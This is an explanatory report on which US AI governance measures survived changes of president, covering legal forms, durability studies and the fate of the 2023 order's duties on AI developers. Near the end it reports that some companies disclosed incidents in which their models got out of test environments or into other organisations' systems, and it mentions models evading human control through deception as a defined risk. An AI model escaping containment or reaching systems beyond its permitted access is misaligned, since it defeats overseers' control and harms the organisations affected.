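# Which AI governance artifacts outlast changes of government, and why

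## What is an AI governance artifact, and when has one survived?

An AI governance artifact is a lasting product of the work by which governments, and bodies acting with them, try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Examples include a legal definition, a technical standard, an office with staff and a budget, and a duty to file a report. In the United States, the presidency has passed from one party to the other three times since 2017, and some artifacts have lasted much longer than others after a handover. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI within hours of returning to office in January 2025, but a Biden-era duty on makers of clinical software stayed on the books for almost two more years.

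Most artifacts belong to one of six kinds.

| Kind | Example | Legal form that carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The meaning of "artificial intelligence" in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | US statute |
| Voluntary standard | The AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Agency publication that nobody must follow |
| Compute threshold | The EU AI Act's presumption of "systemic risk" for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (single arithmetic steps) | EU regulation |
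| Guidance | The US patent office's 2024 advice on using AI tools in its proceedings | Agency notice |
| Institution | The US AI Safety Institute, which NIST established after Biden's 2023 order | Departmental decision |
| Mandate (a legal duty) | Disclosure of how predictive tools in certified health-record software work | Regulation |

An artifact's survival depends more on the last column than on the first. A definition or threshold has no legal force of its own, so it is only as hard to remove as the document that contains it. A mandate can be in an executive order, a regulation or a statute, and these differ greatly in how hard they are to repeal. The AI Safety Institute had no statutory basis. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *AI Pulse Check*, more than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to pass a statute for it in 2024,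 when a change of president was already expected.

### What it takes to undo each legal form

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It has the force of law and stays in effect after its author leaves office, but a later president can revoke it at once without consulting the other branches, as Richards (2021) explained in *Executive Orders*, a primer for Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) illustrates this impermanence with a dispute about union notices. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed him in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in January 2009, each within a month of taking office.

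Congress can protect an executive order by writing its content into statute. According to a 2024 Brookings comparison of the two presidents' AI policies, Congress did this with the American AI Initiative, which Trump had launched by executive order in 2019.

Revoking an executive order does not automatically remove what agencies made under it. Whatever an agency produces has its own legal form, which determines how hard it is to undo. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) describes two cases. In 2019 Trump ordered agencies to adopt internal rules on how they issue guidance. Biden revoked that order on his first day and told agencies to rescind the rules, but some agencies had adopted theirs after public consultation, and the Department of Energy went through a second consultation to drop its own. Obama had earlier revoked a 2007 order on guidance but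 left in place the White House budget office's bulletin that accompanied it.

Guidance, meaning agency documents that interpret the law or announce how officials will use their discretion, is easy to undo. An agency can normally issue guidance without public consultation, so it can withdraw it the same way, usually by publishing a replacement memo. Guidance can still change behaviour substantially while it is in effect, since companies may feel pressure to follow it even though it does not formally bind them.

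A proposed rule is a draft regulation that an agency has published for comment and not yet adopted. It binds nobody. A new administration can withdraw it or simply leave it alone, and neglect can last a long time: the Department of Transportation proposed changes to its environmental reviews in November 2020, in the last weeks of Trump's first term, and the Biden administration formally withdrew them on 17 January 2025, three days before its own departure. (The notice is the Department of Transportation's *Procedures for Considering Environmental Impacts* (2025).)

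New presidents routinely tell agencies to withdraw documents that have been sent to the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but not yet published. Febrizio (2022) counted 42 documents that the Trump administration withdrew from the public-inspection desk in January 2017 and 18 that the Biden administration withdrew in January 2021, most of them notices rather than rules. In 2022 a federal appeals court limited this practice, holding that an agency must consult the public before rescinding a rule that has already reached the desk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking* (2025).

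A final rule is the first form that takes a new administration substantial time to undo. US law treats repealing a regulation as making one, so the agency must publish a proposal, take comments, answer the significant ones and publish a final text. Opponents can then sue. In court the agency has to give good reasons for the change, address any earlier factual findings that contradict it, and consider what Bowers and Sheffner (2021), in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, call "serious reliance interests", the plans and investments people made because of the old rule. The agency cannot easily avoid this process by postponing the rule, because courts treat a suspension as an amendment that needs the same procedure. Short delays can still happen without it. In January 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency delayed 30 rules by 60 days, arguing that it had no time to consult.

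The disclosure duty for clinical software shows how quickly a rule can be repealed. From January 2025, the month Trump took office, certified health-record software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 items of information about the tool. These disclosures, which the trade calls "model cards", included who paid for the tool, what data it learned from and how well it performs, according to the blog Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The health department's technology office, ASTP/ONC, proposed the repeal in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* on 29 December 2025, took comments until 27 February 2026 and issued the final rule on 26 October. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 and a few provisions on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a procedural review by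 GAO, Congress's audit office.

The repeal came about 23 months after the inauguration. The law does not explain all of that time. Eleven months passed before the office published any proposal, although drafting and internal review must have taken up some of them. The repeal also narrowed, from 34 of the software programme's 60 certification criteria in the proposal to 14 in the final version, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The final version still removes the model cards.

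Agencies may skip consultation when they have "good cause", and the White House (2025) told them in an April memorandum to use that exception to repeal regulations they judged "facially unlawful". Courts have generally read the exception narrowly. The health department chose the slower process of consultation for the model cards.

Congress can undo a recent rule more quickly. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, both chambers can reject the rule by simple majority, whereas an ordinary bill usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If the president signs the resolution, the rule is treated as if it had never taken effect. A new Congress can normally use this procedure on rules from the last 60 working days of the old one, so it matters most just after a change of party. It also goes further than an ordinary repeal, because the agency may not issue a "substantially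 the same" rule again unless Congress authorises it.

The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) counted one use of the Act in 2001, 16 in Trump's first term (14 of them in 2017, against rules of the outgoing Obama administration), three in 2021 and 22 in 2025. None of the 22 struck down an AI rule; 18 concerned the environment and the others finance and tax. The window for 2025 opened on 16 August 2024, so the model-card rule, which dates from December 2023, fell outside it. The article credits the Biden White House with protecting its main policies by finishing them early, a claim that calls for some caution because Richard Revesz, a co-author, ran the office that managed the timing. The article's own figures also slightly weaken the claim, since Congress struck down only two of the more than 100 major rules that agencies issued inside the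 window without a court-approved deadline. The window may therefore be less of a threat than its reputation suggests, but the White House had already screened those rules for the risk of disapproval, so they are poor evidence of how a hostile Congress would treat an unscreened rule.

Nine of the 22 disapprovals went beyond the Act's usual reach. Six concerned federal land plans, the oldest from 2022, which the issuing agency had never sent to Congress because it did not consider them rules. Congress counted its deadline for disapproving the plans from when its audit office decided that they were rules. The Act can also apply to some guidance, and agencies have issued plenty of guidance on AI. If later Congresses follow this precedent, they could repeal an old guidance document in a way that also restricts what replaces it.

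Repealing a statute takes another statute. Both chambers must pass the repeal, which in practice takes 60 votes in the Senate, and the president must sign it unless two thirds of each chamber override a veto. A party that wins the presidency and narrow majorities in Congress can therefore revoke any executive order but may still be unable to repeal an ordinary law without votes from the other party.

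A new government can repeal a statute more easily in a parliamentary system such as Britain's than in the United States. A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and faces no filibuster, and the House of Lords can delay most bills by only about a year. European Union law is the hardest of the three to change. Only the European Commission can propose a change to a regulation such as the AI Act, and both the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers vote, must agree to it. The Council usually needs the votes of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population, and an election in one country changes only one of those votes.

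### Three tests of survival

Formal survival means that the text is still legally in force or officially published. Functional survival means that people still do what the artifact made them do, whatever has happened to its text or name. Migration occurs when the body that made an artifact drops it and another government, state or company takes it up.

An invented case shows how an artifact can pass one test of survival and fail another. Suppose a transport ministry issues guidance telling public bus operators to demand a two-page test report from anyone who sells them a driver-monitoring system. A new government withdraws the guidance, which ends its formal survival. But the operators have already put the report into their standard purchasing contract, and sellers keep supplying it because deleting the clause would take more effort than filling in the form. The artifact has therefore survived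 functionally. If a neighbouring country then copies the template into its own law, the artifact has also migrated. Suppose instead that the new government leaves the guidance on the ministry's website but dismisses the staff who read the reports. Sellers notice and stop sending them, so the guidance survives formally but not functionally.

The US Congress can forbid an agency to spend money on enforcing a rule, typically for a year at a time. The rule stays in effect, but its practical status is "less clear", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024).

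The tests also differ in how easy they are to apply. Checking formal survival only requires reading the official text. Checking functional survival requires evidence of what companies and officials do, which is scarcer and often comes from people with a stake in the answer. Establishing migration requires some sign of copying, since two legislatures facing the same problem may well arrive at similar wording independently.

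### Three changes of president

The American record since 2017 turns on three dates.

- 20 January 2017, Obama to Trump. The incoming administration found almost no binding AI policy to keep or discard. Trump later signed two executive orders on AI, in February 2019 and December 2020.
- 20 January 2021, Trump to Biden. Biden inherited those orders and the new National AI Initiative Act. His administration added a non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, voluntary commitments from leading developers in July 2023 and a long executive order that October.
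- 20 January 2025, Biden to Trump. Trump revoked the 2023 order the same day.

The sample is very small and lopsided. In all three handovers, the presidency changed party and the new president's party held both chambers of Congress, though in 2021 it held the Senate only by the vice-president's casting vote. Two of the three brought in Donald Trump. The 2017 handover hardly counts for AI, which leaves two real tests.

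Two changes of president are too few to show whether an artifact survived because it was durable or because it was lucky. An artifact with a 50% chance of being ended at each change would still survive both a quarter of the time. Among twenty such artifacts, about five would look durable by chance.

The effect of legal form is also hard to separate from that of subject matter. Presidents tend to use executive orders where Congress will not act, and Congress often will not act because the parties disagree. Before the 2024 election, Brookings noted that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law and that the White House had steered policy by executive authority, which left the policy especially exposed to a change of president. When such an order is revoked, its weak legal form and the dispute over its content are both plausible causes, and we cannot separate them from a single case.

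It is also too early to tell what will survive the latest change of government. The second Trump administration is less than two years old, and some of the artifacts it inherited are still going through repeal. The model cards, for example, would still have counted as formal survivors in September 2026.

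## How long do policies of other kinds last?

Two changes of president are weak evidence on their own, but political scientists have followed thousands of executive orders, and hundreds of agencies and state laws, through many more. Their studies show how often older policies ended and what made an ending more likely. The studies do not all count the same event as an ending, and for agencies, the choice of which ones to include reversed the result.

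### Agencies, and what a hazard rate is

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) showed that Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study undercounted how many US government agencies had ended. Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended, which fit the long-held scholarly belief that agencies almost never do. But he counted only agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973. This biased his sample towards survivors, because it left out any agency founded and abolished between those years, such as one that lasted from 1930 to 1960.

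Lewis used the federal government's manual to list the agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory bodies, research institutions and offices too small to appear in the manual. Of the 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59%, although the article gives 62%.

Even the corrected percentage is hard to interpret, because an agency founded in 1950 had 47 years in which it could end, while one founded in 1995 had only two. A hazard rate accounts for this difference by measuring the probability that something that has lasted until now will end in the next period, here a year. A rough average is the number of endings divided by the total number of years that all the agencies spent at risk. Lewis's main analysis has 251 endings in 6,477 agency-years, or 3.9% a year. If that rate never changed, an agency would have a 67% chance of lasting ten years (0.961 to the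 tenth power), and half of all agencies would be gone after about 17 years.

The hazard, the rate at which surviving agencies end, does change, and Lewis used a Cox model to find out what it changes with. This standard method estimates how much each factor multiplies the hazard without assuming in advance how the hazard varies with an agency's age. The hazard was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president who was in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when the parties shared them. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

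Most agencies survive a four-year term under an opposing president, even though their yearly risk of ending is 67% higher than under a president of the founding party. If 3% of agencies end each year under a president of the founding party, Lewis's ratio implies that 5% do under an opposing president. These rates are roughly consistent with the 3.9% average, since agencies spent 46% of their years under an opposing president. Over four years, 89% of agencies would survive under a president of the founding party and 81% under an opposing president.

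Agencies were at greatest risk when unified control of government passed from one party to the other. Lewis puts the increase in risk at 236%, but he seems to have added the separate percentage effects together. In a Cox model the effects multiply, so his published coefficients give a hazard nearly five times that of an agency under divided government with no change of party.

Many of these endings were also incomplete. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all changed, even if staff and some of the work carried on. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a Surface Transportation Board to do the commission's remaining work. The Bureau of Mines, which Congress closed the same year, also lost most of its functions. The 59% is therefore the share of agencies that formally ended. The share whose functions ended must be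 lower, though Lewis does not estimate it.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, studied federal agencies from the same period and found that an agency's risk of being abolished did not simply fall with age. They argue that politicians end an agency only after they have learned something about it, which takes time. An agency that has survived its first two years may therefore still have its riskiest years ahead.

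### Executive orders

The main study of how long executive orders last is *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017), in which the political scientist Sharece Thrower developed a theory of their duration and tested it with a Cox model on orders from 1937 to 2013. She found that presidents tend to revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with, and that orders signed while another party controlled Congress last longer. One explanation is that such orders are more moderate to begin with. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower attributes their longer duration to the higher quality and broader consensus that conflict between the branches produces.

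Her later manuscript, *Between Two Fires*, reports that presidents altered half of all orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders falling into more than one group.

Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, rechecked the 2017 study and extended its data to January 2021, for a total of nearly 6,500 orders. About 74% had never been revoked. The recheck also made the causes of revocation look less certain. According to the paper's supplement, the original data named the wrong revoking president for 65 orders. One order that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 accounted for about 23% of all revocations. It revoked more than 360 earlier orders that the White House called "obsolete or inactive", so it was more a cleanup than a change of policy. In the corrected data, most of the estimated political effects could be positive,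 negative or close to zero depending on which control variables the model included. The estimated effect of disagreement between presidents was the most consistent.

Lowande and Poznansky therefore asked a simpler question, whether a president revoked the order during the next full presidential term. The baseline probability of revocation was 11%. It rose by about 4.5 percentage points if the next president came from the other party, and by about 3 points if the order dated from a time when one party held both the presidency and Congress. So even when the other party won the presidency, an order had roughly an 85% chance of lasting through the next term.

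Other counts agree with this finding, though it conflicts with the popular picture of each president undoing the last one's work. Most revocations are by presidents of the same party as the president who issued the order, and 29% are by the president who issued it. James Pfiffner's research, described in George Mason University's *A Study of Presidential Power* (2017), found that the average number of reversals a year did not differ much after a change of party. In their first years, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Donald Trump revoked 11 of Obama's. Obama had signed about 35 orders a year for eight years, so Trump revoked around 4% of them in his first year.

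Some orders and directives fare much worse than the average. Most executive orders deal with matters that few voters have heard of, but where the parties have taken opposite public positions, reversal can be nearly automatic, as with the union notices that four presidents in turn imposed and withdrew. Reagan barred US aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions; Clinton lifted the ban, Bush restored it, Obama lifted it, Trump restored and widened it, and Biden lifted it again. Policies like this do not survive a change of party, whatever the average for their legal form.

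How long an order lasts also depends on what it does. Lowande and Poznansky separated orders that release, move, alter or set aside government property or staff from those that only give instructions. Presidents eventually revoked 21% of the first group and 30% of the second. One order in the first group reserved land near Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada for target practice, and the bombing left the land good for few other uses. Orders in the first group were the majority until the early 1950s and have been about one in five since Reagan. An order that sets up a commission or tells a department to write regulations belongs to the second group, which presidents revoke more often.

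### Federal programmes and statutes

Congress usually changes laws by amending them. It amends existing statutes tens of thousands of times in each two-year term, and an amendment may strengthen a law as easily as weaken it, so studies of amendment don't show how often laws end. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, examined why some major laws keep their original terms while Congress soon rewrites others. They attribute part of the difference to conditions at enactment, particularly whether the parties shared control of government and how far the House and Senate disagreed. They also argue that complex laws change more often because their effects are hard to predict, and that divisive laws are easier for a later majority to reopen.

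Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) studied the survival of federal programmes in a similar way, looking at the politics of enactment and what came afterwards. According to Lowande and Poznansky's summary of this research, how long a new law lasts depends on the party coalitions at the time it is enacted and in later years.

Lowande and Poznansky note that there has been little explicit study of the relative durability of what legislatures and executives enact. Thrower (2025), in *Trump's executive orders can make change*, says that executive orders are less durable than laws or regulations, as their legal forms would suggest. Lewis's finding that a statutory basis halves an agency's risk is the closest to a direct comparison, but it concerns organisations, not duties or definitions. As with the AI cases, the effect of legal form is also hard to separate from that of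 subject matter.

### When repeal fails in court

A new government can also try to end a policy and lose in court. In 2017 Trump tried to end Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, an Obama-era programme that protects from deportation some immigrants who came to the United States as children. The Supreme Court blocked the attempt in 2020 because the Department of Homeland Security had not properly considered the people who relied on the programme. The programme rested on a departmental memo that had never gone through public consultation. An agency may therefore have to give careful reasons for withdrawing even a document it could issue without formal procedure.

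Presidents face less legal risk with their own orders. Courts overturn executive orders infrequently, according to Thrower, and many of Trump's first orders in 2017 escaped legal scrutiny because they only asked agencies to work within their existing powers. *Between Two Fires* adds that the statute people normally use to challenge agency decisions does not cover executive orders, and that challengers have difficulty showing the kind of personal injury a court requires. The courts' protection therefore applies mainly to what agencies did under an order, and it may be temporary. Trump's 2017 travel ban met several legal challenges, and his administration rewrote it until the courts accepted it. An agency that loses over its reasoning can likewise try again with better reasons, if enough of the term is left.

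### What difference does passing a policy make?

The evidence so far is about whether policies lasted, but someone deciding where to put effort also needs to know whether those policies would have existed anyway. If a law is still in force after 50 years because the public wants it, another legislature would probably have passed it if the first attempt had failed. Counting the policies that survived can therefore overstate how much the original votes mattered.

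Successful proposals were more popular than failed ones from the start, so comparing all of them does not solve this problem. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff used close votes instead, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). He traced more than 800 state policies that American voters had approved or rejected since 1900, all in votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage.

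The method is called regression discontinuity. A measure that wins 50.5% of the vote has almost the same support as one that wins 49.5%, and bad weather on polling day might have reversed the results. Across hundreds of such votes, the narrow winners and narrow losers should be alike on average in their popularity, their subject and the strength of the groups behind them, but only the winners became law. If the two groups differ decades later in how often their policies are in force, the vote is the likely cause. This reasoning fails if something else also changes abruptly at the threshold, for example if well-organised campaigns can reliably push a measure just past it.

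Freitas-Groff found that narrow passage raised the chance of a policy being in force 20, 40 and even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, close to 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, but so were close to 40% of those that narrowly failed. Counting only how many passed policies survived would therefore overstate the effect of passage, since about half of the survivors would have been in force without the original victory.

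The losing measures caught up mostly in the first years and decades, as supporters tried again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) observed the same persistence among campaigners in a separate study of land conservation votes, *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*. Towns where a measure barely failed later held about 0.5 more referendums than towns where one barely passed.

After that early period the gap closed very slowly. Freitas-Groff attributes this to people no longer paying attention once the vote is over. He found no sign that passing a policy increases support for it. The effect was similar across policy areas. It grew when he left out arguably obsolete policies, so it did not come from forgotten laws that nobody had bothered to repeal.

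Close votes are unusual, however, and the estimate applies most directly to proposals that could have gone either way. In his simulations, the effect after a century was about a quarter smaller for measures with more than 55% support, because popular ideas tend to pass eventually. He also counted a policy as present if some version of it was in force. The smaller set of congressional bills he examined showed a broadly similar pattern, although bills that failed often returned and passed in a weaker form. For those bills, the first vote may have affected how strict the law was more than whether there was one.

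### How far do the figures carry over to AI?

The long-run results are of little direct use yet, because the main American AI artifacts date from 2019 or later and the shortest interval for which Freitas-Groff reports an effect is 20 years. The one-term figures fit better. About 81% of agencies, by the rough calculation above, and about 85% of executive orders survive a term under the opposing party. An AI artifact that survived January 2025 has therefore done what an ordinary executive order usually does, which is weak evidence that its design protected it.

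By the same figures, Biden's 2023 order on AI looks unusual, because most orders are not revoked on the next president's first day. But Trump had campaigned against it, which makes it more like the ban on abortion-related aid than the average order, and contested orders survive much less often. However, anyone who sorts AI artifacts into contested and uncontested ones after the fact will be influenced by knowing which of them survived.

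Public attention may also make AI policies less secure than land conservation rules, if policies last because people forget about them. Freitas-Groff found that policies persisted less when more public interest was expected after the vote, and interest in AI has risen steeply since most of these artifacts appeared. Because AI changes quickly, a threshold or definition can stay in force after the systems it described have disappeared. It would still count as surviving in these studies, although Lewis's remarks on transferred functions are an exception.

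The rates may also be out of date. Lewis's data stop in 1997, and Lowande and Poznansky's stop in January 2021. In his second term, Trump had signed 217 executive orders by Thanksgiving 2025, almost as many as the 220 he signed in his entire first term. A president who issues orders that often may also revoke them more often, in which case 85% is too high.

None of these studies covers technical standards, voluntary frameworks or agency guidance. Lewis left out advisory and research bodies, which many AI institutions resemble. The one comparison that bears on legal form suggests that statutes last longer than executive action, but the studies give no comparable figure for non-binding documents. There is therefore no base rate for those artifacts, and the only evidence is the AI cases themselves.

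## What became of the duties the 2023 US order placed on AI developers?

The order's duties for AI developers lost their basis when Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The Commerce Department had drafted a regulation to make the main duty permanent but never finished it. In June 2026, however, the same administration asked developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. This resembles a return to the old policy, though most of the details differ.

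### What the order required

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. He based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. The order did not bind any company directly.

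The order defined these models as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and strong performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

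A company cannot be sure before training what its model will be able to do. The order therefore included a provisional test based on the amount of computation used in training, set at 10^26 operations for most models, which applied until Commerce wrote its own criteria. Companies above the line had to tell the government about:

- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from intruders;
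- who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power.

The order required developers to inform the government, but they did not need approval to train or release a model. Until NIST published guidance on red-team tests, a company had to report only the results of tests it had chosen to run on subjects such as biological weapons and self-replication.

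Biden used a different legal basis, the president's emergency economic powers, for duties on cloud companies. He told Commerce to propose regulations requiring American providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have to verify their customers' identities.

### The revocation and the review

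Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, a list of rescissions (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Later that month, in Executive Order 14179, the White House (2025) told three presidential advisers to immediately review all actions agencies had already taken under the revoked order and identify any that stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed.

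Agencies that could not repeal a regulation at once had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. Repeal is slow, but a company with an exemption can stop complying immediately, even though the regulation stays in force until the repeal is complete.

The order set a 60-day deadline for rewriting two memos on the government's own use of AI, but it did not require anyone to publish the results of the wider review. The outcome for developers therefore has to be inferred from what happened to each measure.

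### The proposed reporting rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, published a draft regulation on 11 September 2024 to put the reports on a regular schedule. The draft, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have added AI to the bureau's existing surveys of the defence industry. Developers and cluster owners above the thresholds would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). They would also have had to answer follow-up questions from BIS, according to *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, by the law firm Steptoe.

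Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. Trump's appointees could leave the proposal alone, and BIS appears never to have adopted or formally withdrawn it.

A final BIS reporting rule would probably have stayed in place longer than the draft did, but it is much less clear that companies would have kept sending reports. The disclosure rule for clinical software was finished in time and lasted almost two years. BIS, however, took more than ten months to publish even a draft, and by then the Congressional Review Act's window had already opened. A final reporting rule would therefore have faced possible disapproval by the next Congress, as well as the exemptions that Executive Order 14179 called for.

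### The proposed cloud rule

The cloud rule began with Trump, who on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, ordered Commerce to propose regulations making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January, combined those checks with the AI reports that Biden had added. A provider would have had to report any transaction that it knew could result in a foreign customer training a model useful for hacking. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid reporting by choosing not to find out more.

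Revoking Biden's order removed the instruction behind the AI reports but left Trump's own order on identity checks in place. There is no sign that the checks advanced in 2025, which suggests that policies do not survive mainly because the president in office thought of them. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. No final rule or withdrawal seems to have followed. The change of government explains only part of the delay, since the Biden administration had four years to complete the identity checks and did not.

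### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS adopted the AI Diffusion Rule, publishing it on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. The rule rested on export-control law, so the revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not affect it. It would have required licences to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, on terms that varied by country. It also placed export controls on the weights of certain closed models (those whose weights are not published).

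Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule's main requirements. On 13 May, Commerce told its officials not to enforce them, according to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*. The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. This left it unclear whether the parts that restated older BIS guidance still applied, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

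BIS had trouble agreeing on a replacement. In a regulatory agenda, it said it would rescind "portions" of the rule and issue a more "streamlined" one (quoted in Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. This draft would also have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). Just over a week before the withdrawal, Commerce had called Biden's version "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". A former official cited by Reuters thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration (Freifeld, 2026).

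The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, after it had formally been in place for 22 months. The rescission notice, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), confirms that the government had never enforced the rule. The dispute over what should replace the rule explains the delay better than procedure does, because BIS made the rescission effective on the day of publication and left public comments until afterwards.

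BIS dropped the worldwide licence requirement and the controls on model weights, but kept some of the rule's other provisions, including the worldwide reach of controls on certain foreign-made chips produced with American technology. The same notice added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres must now investigate their customers and those customers' owners. Like the cloud rule, this requirement is meant to establish who is renting the computers, but it applies to different providers and a narrower group of customers.

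### The return of pre-release review

The administration's approach to developers changed in the spring of 2026. Scaling Laws' *Rapid Response* (2026), a podcast recorded in May with the former White House adviser Dean Ball, discussed reported plans to vet frontier models before release. The podcast's notes link the change to Anthropic's Mythos model. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a restricted consumer version, Fable 5. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) describes both as able to write complex code and find software vulnerabilities with minimal prompting.

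The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on 21 May, but the signing fell through after a few last-minute calls. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, wrote that the order was very deferential to the industry and disclaimed any mandatory authority. Trump signed it on 2 June. The delay seems to have changed little, since Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May.

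The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. The benchmark tests how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models score highly enough to become "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and the government and developers would choose those partners together. The order states that nothing in the section containing these measures authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

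Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used compulsion anyway, when BIS sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Letters of this kind impose an export-licence requirement on a single company. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days (Schneider 2026, *Emergency Pod*). Anthropic disabled both models for all users, including Americans (AsiaOne 2026, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). A senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the release (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Bailey called the government's conduct that summer "vibe policymaking", with no clear standard, public explanation or predictable process.

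Officials finished the voluntary framework by 3 August, but the official who confirmed this would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared on 10 September.

By 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems. That day, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on frontier models, which Trump posted on his social network. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as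 intended), covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that nobody announced a means of enforcing it. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but found that other questions about governing frontier AI remained open.

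### How the schemes compare

| | 2023 order | June 2026 order and its framework | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Amount of training computation, until Commerce set its own criteria | Performance on a classified cyber benchmark | Training and deploying frontier models |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security, test results and clusters | Up to 30 days with the model itself | No reports specified; findings go to the company's board |
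| Legal force | Mandatory once Commerce required the reports | Voluntary, with licensing ruled out | Voluntary |
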